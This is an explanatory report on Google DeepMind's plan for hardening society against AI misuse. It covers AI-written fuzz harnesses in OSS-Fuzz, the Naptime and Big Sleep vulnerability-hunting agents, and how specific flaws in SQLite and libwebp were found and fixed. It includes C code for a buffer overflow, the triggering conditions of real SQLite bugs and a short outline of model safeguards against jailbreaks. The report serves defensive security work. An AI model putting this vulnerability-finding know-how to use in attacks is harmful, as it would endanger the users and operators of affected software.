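# Hardening Society Against AI Misuse: Google DeepMind's Plan and Its Results

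## What is Google DeepMind's plan for hardening society against AI misuse?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses the term "societal readiness" to mean using AI systems to harden society's defences against AI misuse. Hardening something means making it more difficult to attack before an attack comes. Examples would include repairing a power company's software and building a system that spots an epidemic in its first weeks.

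In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) present hardening society against AI misuse as one part of a much larger plan. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. The plan addresses severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They think society, not Google DeepMind, should set the exact threshold, but they place a self-driving car crash below it, since ordinary cars kill people regularly, and the permanent destruction of humanity well above it. They think developers can handle most risks by releasing a system in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Severe harm can't be handled that way, so defences must be in place before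 there is evidence of the harm.

The paper deals mainly with two sources of such harm, misuse and misalignment. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of its developer. Using a system includes asking it for something, modifying it and deploying it. For example, a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure misuses it. Misalignment occurs when the AI system itself knowingly causes the harm. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which announced the paper, defines misuse more briefly as a human deliberately using an AI system for harmful purposes. This definition omits the condition that the use goes against the developer's intent. Under the paper's definition, a government that trained a model for sabotage and then used it for sabotage would not be misusing it, because the government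 is the developer.

Google DeepMind argues that laws, police forces and social norms are fairly good at stopping people from deliberately causing severe harm, partly by making it impossible and partly by making it unattractive. AI could weaken these protections before institutions have time to adapt. It could give one person weapons expertise and the equivalent of a large workforce, help that person avoid detection, and remove the need for accomplices.

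The plan is mainly to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. A developer first tests whether a model has such capabilities. If it does, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around those refusals. Classifiers and human reviewers look for users trying to extract dangerous help, and can end a conversation or move the user to a weaker model. Only vetted users get access to the riskiest capabilities. The developer also protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could remove the safeguards with a little more training. Red teams, testers who play the attacker, then try to break all of these defenses. The laboratory puts this into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post updated in April 2026, added "tracked capability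 levels" to the framework to spot less extreme risks sooner.

All of these measures apply to one company's models. Shah and colleagues concede that if one developer adopts them and others do not, an adversary can switch to a less secure system. Hardening is the only misuse measure that would still help in that case, because a power station with sound software is harder to break into whichever model the intruder uses, but they do not draw this conclusion.

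### What section 5.7 contains

Google DeepMind covers societal readiness in section 5.7, a short section near the end of the chapter on misuse. The stated aim is to keep the resources and capabilities needed to cause severe harm "relatively high" despite AI assistance. The extended abstract makes a stronger claim, that such measures can help ensure that bad actors, even with dangerous capabilities, "would not be able to cause severe harm". The weaker claim is easier to defend, since hardening a target makes it harder to attack but seldom makes an attack impossible.

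Google DeepMind's plan is to use the AI capabilities that create the risk for defence as well. This is meant to shift the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend. For example, a program that can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for the system's owner, who may be able to look first. Seven examples follow.

Google DeepMind proposes early detection of pandemics as a defence against biological risks. One method is to search publicly available data, as the Australian system EPIWATCH does. Another is metagenomic sequencing of wastewater, in which laboratories read the genetic material of all organisms in sewage and look for fragments whose quantity grows roughly exponentially. This would reveal a spreading germ even if nobody had seen it before. Google DeepMind also suggests a privacy-preserving system through which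 people report infections in their community and track their own risk and the precautions it calls for, but does not explain what AI would contribute to it. Elsewhere in the paper, it calls biosecurity a field in which defence is especially difficult.

The plan lists two kinds of tools for information defence, which is meant to counter persuasion. The first is anti-scam tools, such as SynthID, Google DeepMind's technology for putting a hidden watermark into AI-generated content and recognising it later. The second is anti-misinformation tools, which the plan describes only as "community notes for the entire internet". Community Notes is a feature of the social network X that lets users add context to misleading posts.

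For cyber defence, Google DeepMind suggests working with companies that run critical national infrastructure, such as power utilities, to patch software flaws that an attacker could use. It also wants hardened software systems and better anomaly detection, meaning programs that watch a network and raise an alarm at unusual behaviour, with a lower rate of false positives. Suppose a utility's detector examines a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and wrongly flags one harmless event in a hundred. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms alongside the ten real ones, and the staff will stop reading them.

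The plan for hardening society, in section 5.7, takes up less than a page of a paper that runs to 145, by the count in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). Monitoring and access restrictions get about two pages each. The abstract, the conclusion and the numbered strategy in the introduction all summarize the misuse strategy without mentioning hardening, and Dragan and colleagues leave it out of their announcement. It gets two sentences in the extended abstract and appears among the materials for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use. Unlike the sections around it, 5.7 cites no research. It does not specify who would carry out the proposals, and it gives no budget, deadline or measure of success.

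The plan sets no target, partly because of its scope. Google DeepMind describes the paper as a research agenda and limits it to technical measures that a developer can take. It sets aside governance, which it calls equally important, if not more so. Google DeepMind also has no authority over power companies or public-health agencies. But without a target, nobody can check whether the plan is on course, and outsiders have to judge it by the tools Google has built, most of which are for software.

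### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Browsers and phones use a small library of code called libwebp to display pictures in the WebP format. Because of a mistake in the library, certain malformed pictures made it write more data into a block of memory than the block could hold, overwriting whatever lay beyond. A flaw like this, which an attacker can use to make software do what its owner does not want, is called a vulnerability. Code or a procedure that uses it is called an exploit. Popa and Flynn (2025) recall in *Introducing CodeMender* that an attacker used this flaw in a "zero-click" exploit against iPhones, one that works without the owner tapping on anything. The vulnerability was a zero-day at the time, meaning that no fix existed and defenders had had zero days to prepare one.

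Once the flaw came to light, the library's developers wrote a patch, a code change that removed it. A patch protects a device only after someone installs it, and libwebp is built into many other programs, so the makers of each program had to add the corrected version and release their own update. After the fix was public but before a given phone or laptop received it, the flaw on that device was an n-day, meaning it was publicly known and had a fix but could still be exploited. This interval, called the patch gap, is dangerous because the published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was.

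The usual automated way to catch such a mistake earlier is fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of altered inputs, here slightly damaged pictures, and watches for crashes. Fuzzing has found many flaws, but Popa and Flynn note that vulnerabilities remain hard to find and fix even with it. A more thorough remedy addresses the cause. The developers of libwebp wrote it in C, which allows a program to read or write memory that it should not touch. Languages such as Java and Rust are built to prevent this, a property called memory safety.

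Google's engineers support libwebp, but much open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, depends on maintainers who review and accept changes, often without pay. They also have to handle every report of a flaw. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that many projects have a small group of maintainers and some have only one. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the team behind OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large part of internet traffic, says AI has increased the reports and enquiries to its security inbox from about nine a month to roughly 70 by August 2026.

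### The teams, and which tools came first

Google formed Google DeepMind, which wrote the paper and builds the Gemini models, in 2023 by merging the London company DeepMind with its Google Brain group. Project Zero is a team of Google researchers who since 2014 have looked for zero-days in widely used software, including other companies' products. Google's open-source security team runs OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Mandiant, a firm that Google bought in 2022, investigates break-ins for the victims, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks attackers and counts the zero-days they use. Because Google makes the tools, sells some of them and publishes many of the figures on the attacks they are supposed to stop, outside evidence is preferable where it exists.

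Several of the tools are older than the plan.

| Made public | Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | OSS-Fuzz | Continuous fuzzing of open-source projects |
| 2023 | AI-written fuzz harnesses | Small programs, written by language models, that let OSS-Fuzz reach more code |
| 2023 | SynthID | Watermarks for AI-generated content |
| 2024 | Big Sleep | An AI agent that searches for unknown vulnerabilities |
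| April 2025 | *The paper appears* | |
| October 2025 | CodeMender | An AI agent that writes patches |
| September 2026 | Mantis | Open-source software for finding, ranking and fixing vulnerabilities |
| September 2026 | Fairwind Program | Access to Google's cyber-defence tools for governments and selected partners |

SynthID is the only Google tool that Shah and colleagues name in section 5.7. They do not name Big Sleep there, although this joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind was already running and their reference list includes the post that introduced it. They cite its forerunner, a Project Zero experiment called Naptime, for the danger that AI will help attackers find zero-days faster. They also cite it for the finding that a few techniques, including access to software tools and step-by-step reasoning, raised performance on a security benchmark by up to twenty times.

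CodeMender is a less clear case. Raluca Ada Popa and Four Flynn, who announced it, both co-wrote the paper. They wrote in October 2025 that they had been building CodeMender for six months, so the work began at about the time the paper came out, but they mention neither the paper nor societal readiness. Google opened a preview to its cloud customers in July 2026 (Help Net Security, *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches*, 2026), and the tool was still in preview that November (Help Net Security, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*, 2026). Mantis came out on 2 September 2026 (ITmedia, *トークン消費85％減 Googleが脆弱性を自動修正するオープンソースハーネス「Mantis」公開*).

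The Fairwind Program is the closest match to anything in section 5.7. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced it on the same day as Mantis. The program gives government agencies, national cyber authorities and operators of critical infrastructure a version of CodeMender that runs on a model Google has specialised for security work. This is very nearly the partnership with power utilities that the section proposed seventeen months earlier. According to BusinessToday's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*, Google puts the number of participants at more than 650 and its wider spending on cybersecurity at over $100 million. Of that, $36 million goes to 35 American "cyber clinics" that support more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. These figures measure effort, not how many participants now run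 software that is harder to break into.

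## How do language models write fuzz harnesses for OSS-Fuzz?

Google's oldest effort to harden software with language models is in fuzzing. A fuzzer cannot test a library by itself, because a library is a collection of functions that does not run on its own. Someone has to write a fuzz harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to some of those functions. By 2023, OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had automated most of the other steps, but a shortage of harnesses limited how much code it could test.

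### How a fuzzer finds a flaw

A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, called seeds. For an image library, these would be ordinary pictures. It copies a seed and alters the copy by flipping a bit, deleting some bytes or splicing in part of another seed, then runs the code on the result.

Coverage feedback makes fuzzing better than guesswork. When developers prepare a program for fuzzing, the compiler adds counters that record which parts of the code run. If an altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Otherwise the fuzzer usually discards it. *libFuzzer*, which comes with the LLVM compiler tools, works this way.

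Suppose a file format begins with a four-byte marker, and the program checks it one byte at a time. Guessing blindly would take about 4.3 billion attempts (256 to the fourth power). With feedback, the fuzzer detects that the first correct byte reaches new code, so it keeps that input and only has to find the second byte. Four searches of about 256 guesses each total roughly a thousand attempts, plus those that alter the wrong byte.

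The fuzzer also needs a way to detect errors. In C, writing one byte past the end of a block of memory often has no visible effect, and the program keeps running with damaged data. Developers therefore compile the code with a sanitizer, which adds checks to memory accesses. AddressSanitizer stops the program when it accesses memory outside a permitted block, and prints the chain of function calls that led there. LeakSanitizer reports memory that the program allocated but never released.

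### A short example

This C function reads a name from a message. A valid message consists of the letter N, a byte giving the name's length, and the name.

```c
int parse_name(struct parser *p, const uint8_t *in, size_t size) {
    char name[16];
    if (size < 2 || in[0] != 'N') return -1;
    size_t n = in[1];
    if (n > size - 2) return -1;   /* message shorter than it claims */
    memcpy(name, in + 2, n);       /* the flaw: n can exceed 16 */
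    return parser_store(p, name, n);
}
```

The function checks that the message really contains `n` bytes of text, but it doesn't check that they fit into the 16 bytes it has set aside. A correct harness looks like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    struct parser *p = parser_new();   /* setup */
    if (p == NULL) return 0;
    parse_name(p, data, size);         /* the call under test */
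    parser_free(p);                    /* clean-up */
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this harness repeatedly with different bytes. If the seed is N, 3, "Ann" and the fuzzer changes the N, the run ends at the first check. If it raises the length to 200 instead, the run ends at the second check, and the fuzzer keeps that input because no earlier input had failed this check. Eventually it produces a message with a length byte of 30 and at least 30 bytes of text. `memcpy` writes 30 bytes into a space for 16, AddressSanitizer stops the program, and the fuzzer saves the message so that anyone can reproduce the crash.

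Now suppose the same library has a function called `parse_date` with a worse flaw. The harness never calls `parse_date`, so the fuzzer won't find the flaw even after a billion runs. Code can also go untested inside functions that a harness does call. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the compression library zlib. A harness called the main compression function but never supplied the optional file header, so the code that handles the header's extra data never ran. Changing the input couldn't help, because the harness left out the header every time. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) reported that OSS-Fuzz reached around 30% of a project's code on average.

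A language model that writes a harness has to get the setup, the arguments and the clean-up right, and compiling the code won't reveal whether it has. Here are three ways to spoil the example:

- If the model leaves out `parser_new` and passes an empty pointer, the first valid message can crash the program inside `parser_store`.
- If it passes the number 64 instead of `size`, a five-byte message with a length byte of 10 gets past both checks, and `memcpy` reads beyond the end of the message.
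- If it leaves out `parser_free`, every run leaks memory.

A mistake in the harness can cause a false crash, in which the sanitizer's report names a function in the library although the library works as its developers intended. These crashes can be hard to recognise. Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseCrashReducer*, show a harness for the photo library libraw that passed random bytes to an internal function expecting a finished image object. The function doesn't check its input because its callers are supposed to have built the object properly. Lyu and colleagues describe a harness for the video library libaom that let the fuzzer choose between two image layouts but always reserved memory for the smaller one. The crash occurred several calls deep in the video encoder, and PromeFuzz, an academic harness generator, wrongly classed it as a flaw in the library.

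### Google's pipeline

Google tried using language models to write fuzz harnesses in 2023, released the code as OSS-Fuzz-Gen in January 2024 and extended it that year. By November 2024, the process worked as follows.

1. A tool called Fuzz Introspector finds code that the existing harnesses barely test.
2. The software writes a prompt containing the source code of a function and examples of other code that calls it. Google later added type definitions and existing unit tests, so that the model would have fewer details to invent.
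3. The model writes a harness and the software compiles it. If that fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.
4. The harness runs for a short time. An instant crash suggests a mistake in the harness, and the model revises it.
5. The harness runs for longer, and the software measures which lines it reaches that the human-written harnesses did not.
6. For each crash, the model receives the crash report, the harness and the relevant project code, and has to say whether the harness or the project is at fault.

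The 2023 version could repair only compilation errors. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) gives examples of the later repairs. One harness for the database SQLite tried to open data in a table that didn't exist, and the model added a command to create the table first. Another harness caused a crash in the compression library snappy that looked like a dangerous memory error. The model correctly traced the crash to the harness, which had released data the library still needed.

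OSS-Fuzz-Gen has since become a group of agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on the results. As Amusuo and colleagues describe it, one agent writes the first harness, another improves it, a third studies coverage and a fourth examines crashes with a debugger. The agents repeat these steps until they find a real flaw, coverage stops growing or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

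### Results up to 2024

At first the harnesses in Google's 2023 experiment did not compile. After several rounds of changes to the prompts, coverage rose by between 1.5% and 31%, depending on the project. New harnesses for tinyxml2, a library that reads XML files, raised its line coverage from 38% to 69%, which Google estimated would have taken a person at least a day. One harness also rediscovered CVE-2022-3602, a known flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. (A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue.)

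When Google (2024) released the framework in January 2024, it reported coverage gains of up to 29% in 160 projects. It also reported new vulnerabilities in cJSON and libplist, two libraries that had already been fuzzed for years. The tool's documentation lists 297 projects in that month's experiment, so the model wrote no harness that increased coverage in 137 of them (46%).

On 20 November 2024 Google announced coverage gains in 272 projects, with more than 370,000 newly covered lines, and 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. It also highlighted a 7,000% increase in one project, from 77 covered lines to 5,434. According to Google's documentation, that project was the oneDNN library, and its old harnesses had compiled only 210 lines of its code. The 370,000 lines, about 1,360 per project, are a better measure of the tool than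 a percentage calculated from so small a base.

Not all of the bugs were in newly covered code. In cJSON, the fuzzer found one in a function that already had a human-written harness. Google explains that running every line of a function doesn't test every combination of settings and values, so a second harness for the same code can still be worth writing.

The best-known find was CVE-2024-9143, a flaw in OpenSSL. Google thought it had probably been there for two decades and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. OpenSSL (2024) confirmed that the flaw could make a program read or write memory out of bounds, and did not rule out that an attacker could use it to run code. It rated the severity as low because an attacker would need an application that accepts unusual elliptic-curve settings from untrusted sources, and the protocols its developers knew of don't allow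 the problematic values. OpenSSL received the report on 16 September and published a fix on 16 October, but considered the flaw too minor for an immediate release. The case is good evidence that AI-written harnesses can reach old, neglected code in a well-tested library, but weak evidence that they prevented an attack.

AI-written harnesses had found 30 bugs and vulnerabilities by October 2025, up from 26, according to Amusuo and colleagues. OSS-Fuzz as a whole had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025, so the AI-written harnesses account for about one in 400. The comparison is a little unfair to these harnesses because they had to find what years of fuzzing had missed. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), a Google post from July 2026, gives no newer count and still names only OpenSSL as an example.

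### Failure rates in 2025 and 2026

Amusuo and colleagues at Purdue University and Google ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen on 1,555 functions. It produced 4,835 crashes, and by their count 70% were false. They attribute the false crashes to the tool often calling internal library functions directly, which bypasses the outer functions that would normally reject malformed data.

Two added agents reduce the number of false crashes, which the project's own code could never cause. One works out the rules for calling a function before the model writes the harness, and it cut the number of crashes by 2–8%. The other checks after a crash whether the project's own code could produce the same conditions, and it cut the number of reported crashes by 57–61%. The system uses both because overly strict rules for the harness could hide real bugs. Each harness cost less than a dollar.

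In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three harness generators, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human writers. They took 100 human-written harnesses from 39 OSS-Fuzz projects, hid each one and had every generator write a replacement. A harness counted as working if it compiled and reached any of the library's code.

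| Author of the harness | Working harnesses out of 100 | Average line coverage | Cost per harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 17.7% | not given |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 64 | 10.8% | $2.43 |
| PromeFuzz | 74 | 12.5% | $1.98 |
| QuartetFuzz | 96 | 17.7% | $1.65 |

The human score had to be 100 because the researchers chose only harnesses with a stable record. They also developed QuartetFuzz and modified the other two tools for the test. OSS-Fuzz-Gen had a further disadvantage because Google designed it to add to a project's existing harnesses, and here it had to replace them. Even with a 2026 model, it failed in more than a third of cases.

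Lyu and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model, DeepSeek V3.2. They counted branches, the alternative paths that code can take at each decision. On the 15 libraries that every system could process, the harnesses already in OSS-Fuzz reached 81,757 branches, those from OSS-Fuzz-Gen reached 53,159, and those from their system, FuzzAgent, reached 137,900. FuzzAgent looks for the branch that blocks progress and works out which function calls would get past it. In the zlib example, it would add the call that supplies the missing header. A full run cost $3.17 per library on average.

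They also checked by hand the crashes that each academic tool had classed as real flaws. PromeFuzz was wrong in 315 of 316 cases, ProteusFuzz in 435 of 439 and PromptFuzz in 84 of 89. FuzzAgent, which inspects the objects in memory when the crash happens and then looks up the rules that apply to them, was wrong in 26 of 128. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the other 102. Working in the table's sense is weak evidence that a harness finds real flaws, since most of PromeFuzz's harnesses compiled and reached the library but nearly all the flaws it reported were false.

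*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes improvements that raised the success rate within three attempts on 243 OSS-Fuzz targets by about 20% over earlier methods. False crashes remained because the models did not reliably account for what the library's functions require and which code owns a given block of memory.

People make such mistakes too. Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to audit 586 harnesses already running in OSS-Fuzz and found faults in 53, or 9%. Maintainers confirmed 45 of them. Correcting one OpenSSL harness exposed an out-of-bounds read that had been in the library's DES cipher code for more than 25 years.

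The researchers then had QuartetFuzz write new harnesses for 23 projects. These produced 81 crashes, and the system attributed 44 of them (54%) to its own harnesses. That is not far below the 70% for OSS-Fuzz-Gen, so much of the benefit came from sorting the crashes before reporting them. After a few further runs, the researchers sent 42 reports. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29, rejected two and had yet to decide on 11. The researchers put their false-positive rate at 4.8%, which counts the 11 undecided reports as real. Among the 31 decided reports, the rate is 6.5%, which is still low enough for maintainers to take further reports seriously.

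Maintainers' trust may be harder to win. Before this work, Sheng and colleagues contacted the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects, and 58% never replied. Those who replied worried mainly about false reports, having received many from earlier automated tools.

### What fuzzing misses, and why Google still uses it

A fuzzer flags crashes, sanitizer reports and runs that take too long or use too much memory. It would miss a web service that hands over a customer's file without checking who is asking, because nothing crashes and every memory access is legal. It would also miss a shop that accepts an order for a negative quantity and pays the customer. Developers can add their own checks to a harness, such as checking that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, but they have to know the rule in advance. The 30 finds listed in the Google documentation reflect this limit.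 Twenty-eight are memory errors, and the other two are a flaw that lets an attacker run code through a Java project and a text-matching pattern that can stall a program.

AI agents that read code can also look for logic errors and missing permission checks. Google has one called Big Sleep. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*, its researchers expected in November 2024 that fuzzing would remain at least as effective as their agent, but they hoped the agent would catch what fuzzing missed.

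In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram defended fuzzing on different grounds in a post announcing that OSS-Fuzz would attach AI-written patches to some of its reports. They call fuzzing "vital" because agentic scanners often produce many false positives, while OSS-Fuzz has a "near-zero" rate. They add that continuously scanning a large codebase with the most capable models available would be too expensive for most projects, even if the scanners made no mistakes. They give no figures for either claim.

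The claim about false positives is plausible for OSS-Fuzz as it stands, because every report comes with an input that reproduces the crash, and people wrote most of the harnesses. But a reproducible crash can still come from a mistake in the harness rather than a bug in the library. If the service added AI-written harnesses without checking them, it would lose much of the reliability that Kilian and Ingram praise.

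The argument is stronger on cost. Sheng and colleagues spent about $300 in model fees on harnesses for 23 projects, or about $13 per project. Once a harness exists, it can run for years on ordinary computers without further model fees, and Google pays for the computers. A scanner that relies on a frontier model incurs fees each time it scans the code. Fuzzing still takes some upkeep. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of 968,922 OSS-Fuzz builds (the automatic compilations that precede fuzzing), of which 91,240 failed. When a build fails, the newest code isn't fuzzed until someone repairs the build.

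## How does an AI agent such as Big Sleep find unknown vulnerabilities?

The AI agent Big Sleep searches for vulnerabilities much as a human researcher does. It reads source code, forms a hypothesis about where a mistake might be, and runs the program to test it. Google's researchers hoped it would catch bugs that fuzzing missed.

### Project Naptime

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Google's Project Zero team had been developing since mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) described Naptime in June 2024.

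Glazunov and Brand were responding to CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. Its memory-safety tests give a language model the source code of a small C++ program and ask for an input that crashes the program or makes it print a score it could not normally reach. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. Models did badly, and Meta concluded that in their current state they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand thought the test was unrealistically hard, because human researchers find flaws by trying something, seeing what happens and trying again.

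Naptime therefore gives the model four tools:

- A code browser shows the source code of any function or variable and lists the places that refer to it.
- A Python interpreter runs short scripts, for calculations and for building exact inputs.
- A debugger runs the program on an input, pauses at a chosen line and shows the values in memory there. AddressSanitizer is switched on, as in fuzzing.
- A reporter lets the model declare success or give up. If it declares success, a separate controller checks whether the program really crashed.

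The controller matters because language models can produce convincing explanations of flaws that don't exist. If an explanation is wrong, the program keeps running instead of crashing, and the controller rejects the explanation.

Glazunov and Brand published a complete run by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The program under test reads a four-byte number, a four-byte length and then a text of that length. It copies the text into a 32-byte space without checking that it fits. Given Meta's prompt, GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a row of As. The program read the first four As as a length of more than a billion and stopped with an error because the text was far too short.

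With Naptime, GPT-4 read the code one function at a time and found the unchecked copy. Its first input was the length 40 and forty As, but it left out the number that should come before the length, so the program again read As as the length. This time the debugger returned the error message and the values the program had read. GPT-4 worked out that the number was missing, added it and ran the program again. The program copied forty letters into the 32-byte space, and AddressSanitizer reported the overflow.

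Glazunov and Brand reported that the best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on harder memory-corruption tests. The twentyfold gain that Google DeepMind's paper cites comes from the buffer-overflow scores, which compare a single attempt with the best of at least ten. With twenty attempts under each method, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 on those tests with Meta's prompt and 1.00 with Naptime, a fivefold gain. Some of the harder tests contained an easy crash that Meta had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, again with twenty attempts each and with AddressSanitizer on for both.

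The benchmark also left out the hardest part of the job, which is working out where to look in a real codebase, because each test program was short and certain to contain a flaw. Glazunov and Brand said that such tools needed to improve substantially before they would affect the daily work of security researchers.

### Starting from a known bug

Variant analysis is one way to decide where to look for vulnerabilities. It starts from a known bug and searches for similar ones. Suppose an image library has ten functions, one for each file format, and a developer adds a missing length check to one of them. A researcher would read that fix and then look for the same omission in the other nine.

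Google Project Zero chose this method for two reasons when Google DeepMind joined the project and Naptime became Big Sleep. Attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that developers had already patched, so fuzzing was evidently missing them. Language models also seemed better suited to a narrow task than to an open-ended search. The agent can start from the theory that "this was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere".

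The team tried this on SQLite, a database engine built into many applications. Earlier in 2024, Team Atlanta had found a flaw in SQLite during a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the Big Sleep team wanted to see whether its agent could find a more serious one. They collected recent commits, recorded changes to the code, and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining commit, they gave the agent the developer's description and the changed lines, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that nobody had fixed.

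### The SQLite flaw of 2024

SQLite's `generate_series` feature produces a table of consecutive numbers. When a query puts a condition on one of the table's columns, SQLite passes that column's number to a function called `seriesBestIndex`, which subtracts one and uses the result as a position in a seven-item list. ROWID, the built-in identifier of a row, has the column number −1, so the function writes to position −2, before the start of the list. This error is called a stack buffer underflow because the list is stored on the stack, the memory that holds a function's working values.

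In Project Zero's tests, the write damaged part of a pointer, which is a stored memory address. The program followed the damaged address moments later. The team judged that an attacker could probably exploit this.

The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found the flaw as follows:

1. It read a large commit about conditions in database queries and suspected that SQLite mishandled them in two functions.
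2. It adapted the test that came with the commit, but the test failed because it needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite lacked.
3. It searched the code for a similar feature that was available and chose `generate_series`.
4. It wrote a query using that feature, and the program crashed in `seriesBestIndex`, which was not one of the functions it had suspected.
5. It traced the crash to the value −1 and wrote a one-line query that reproduces it, asking for the row of `generate_series` whose ROWID is 1.

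The team called the agent's original hypothesis "quite vague" and said the bug was only loosely related to the commit. Human researchers also often find bugs while looking for something else. The agent explained the flaw clearly only after the crash, so its ability to run code contributed at least as much as its reading of the code. The crash came from an internal check that developers switch off in released software. The human team tested a release build and found the damaged pointer.

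Fuzzing had missed the bug partly because of the harnesses. The one in OSS-Fuzz did not include `generate_series`, and another contained an older copy of the function without the mistake. The team ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the program that the agent had tested to see whether a better set-up would have been enough. The sample inputs already contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`, but AFL found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. Coverage feedback helped little, probably because a condition on ROWID runs much the same code as a condition on any other column. Most random changes to a database query also make it invalid, so the program rejects it early.

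The team conceded that AFL was poorly suited to this kind of text. The experiment shows that an agent can find a flaw that ordinary fuzzing missed, but it does not show that agents are better than fuzzers, and the team did not claim this.

The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release. No user had to install a patch, so attackers had no patch gap to exploit.

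### Did Big Sleep foil an attack?

In July 2025, Google's Walker (2025) wrote in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers. He said Google had been able to "actually predict" that someone was about to use the flaw and had stopped the attempt. He believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

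The flaw affects queries that calculate totals over very many columns. SQLite numbers each column but stores the number in a field that can't hold values above 32,767. It cuts off part of any larger number, so it looks in the wrong place in memory.

In Google's other statements, people play a larger part in the discovery. A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the company's threat intelligence group had seen signs of attackers "staging a zero day" but could not tell which flaw they meant to use. The group passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that a person doing the agent's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. Analysts therefore made the prediction, and the agent sped up a search they had started. The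 public record of the flaw, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

Outsiders can confirm that the flaw was real. Coopersmith (2025) noted in *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing list, that SQLite had fixed it in a version released on 28 June, more than two weeks before Google's announcement. Only Google has said that attackers knew of the flaw and were about to use it, and according to The Record the company would not identify them or describe the clues. The entry that CIRCL reproduces includes an assessment from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which lists a proof of concept but no active exploitation. One would expect this whether Google had stopped an attack in time or nobody had been about to launch one.

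The word "critical" is also open to dispute. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rates the flaw one step lower, as "Important", because an attacker must already be able to send database queries to SQLite. Red Hat knew of no evidence that the flaw lets an attacker run code. SQLite's developers argue that anyone who can run arbitrary queries can already halt an application, so a query that crashes it is not a new vulnerability. Still, attackers often combine flaws, and one that is useless alone can be the second step of a break-in. As with libwebp, applications also had to include the corrected version, so Google could at most have stopped attacks on updated software.

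The evidence supports a modest version of Walker's claim, that Big Sleep helped analysts quickly identify a real flaw that attackers may have been preparing to use.

### From single finds to hundreds

In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found twenty vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the video library FFmpeg. Google did not give their severity at the time because they were still unfixed. FFmpeg's volunteers later got into a dispute with Google over who should fix such flaws.

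AI agents found many more vulnerabilities in 2026, mainly in Google's own browser, Chrome. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Big Sleep had found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025. Early in 2026 the Chrome team built its own agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps (different from a fuzz harness). Using Gemini, the harness found a flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over the part of Chrome that displays web pages could have used the flaw to read files on the user's computer.

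The team then extended the harness to use several models and draw on a record of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and every change to its code. Developers write short files explaining which parts of the program should not trust which others. A "critic" agent reads these files and judges the findings separately from the agent that made them. The team also scans the same code more than once, since a model may find different flaws on different runs. Big Sleep and CodeMender, Google's patch-writing agent, check new changes every 24 hours, and in May 2026 these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

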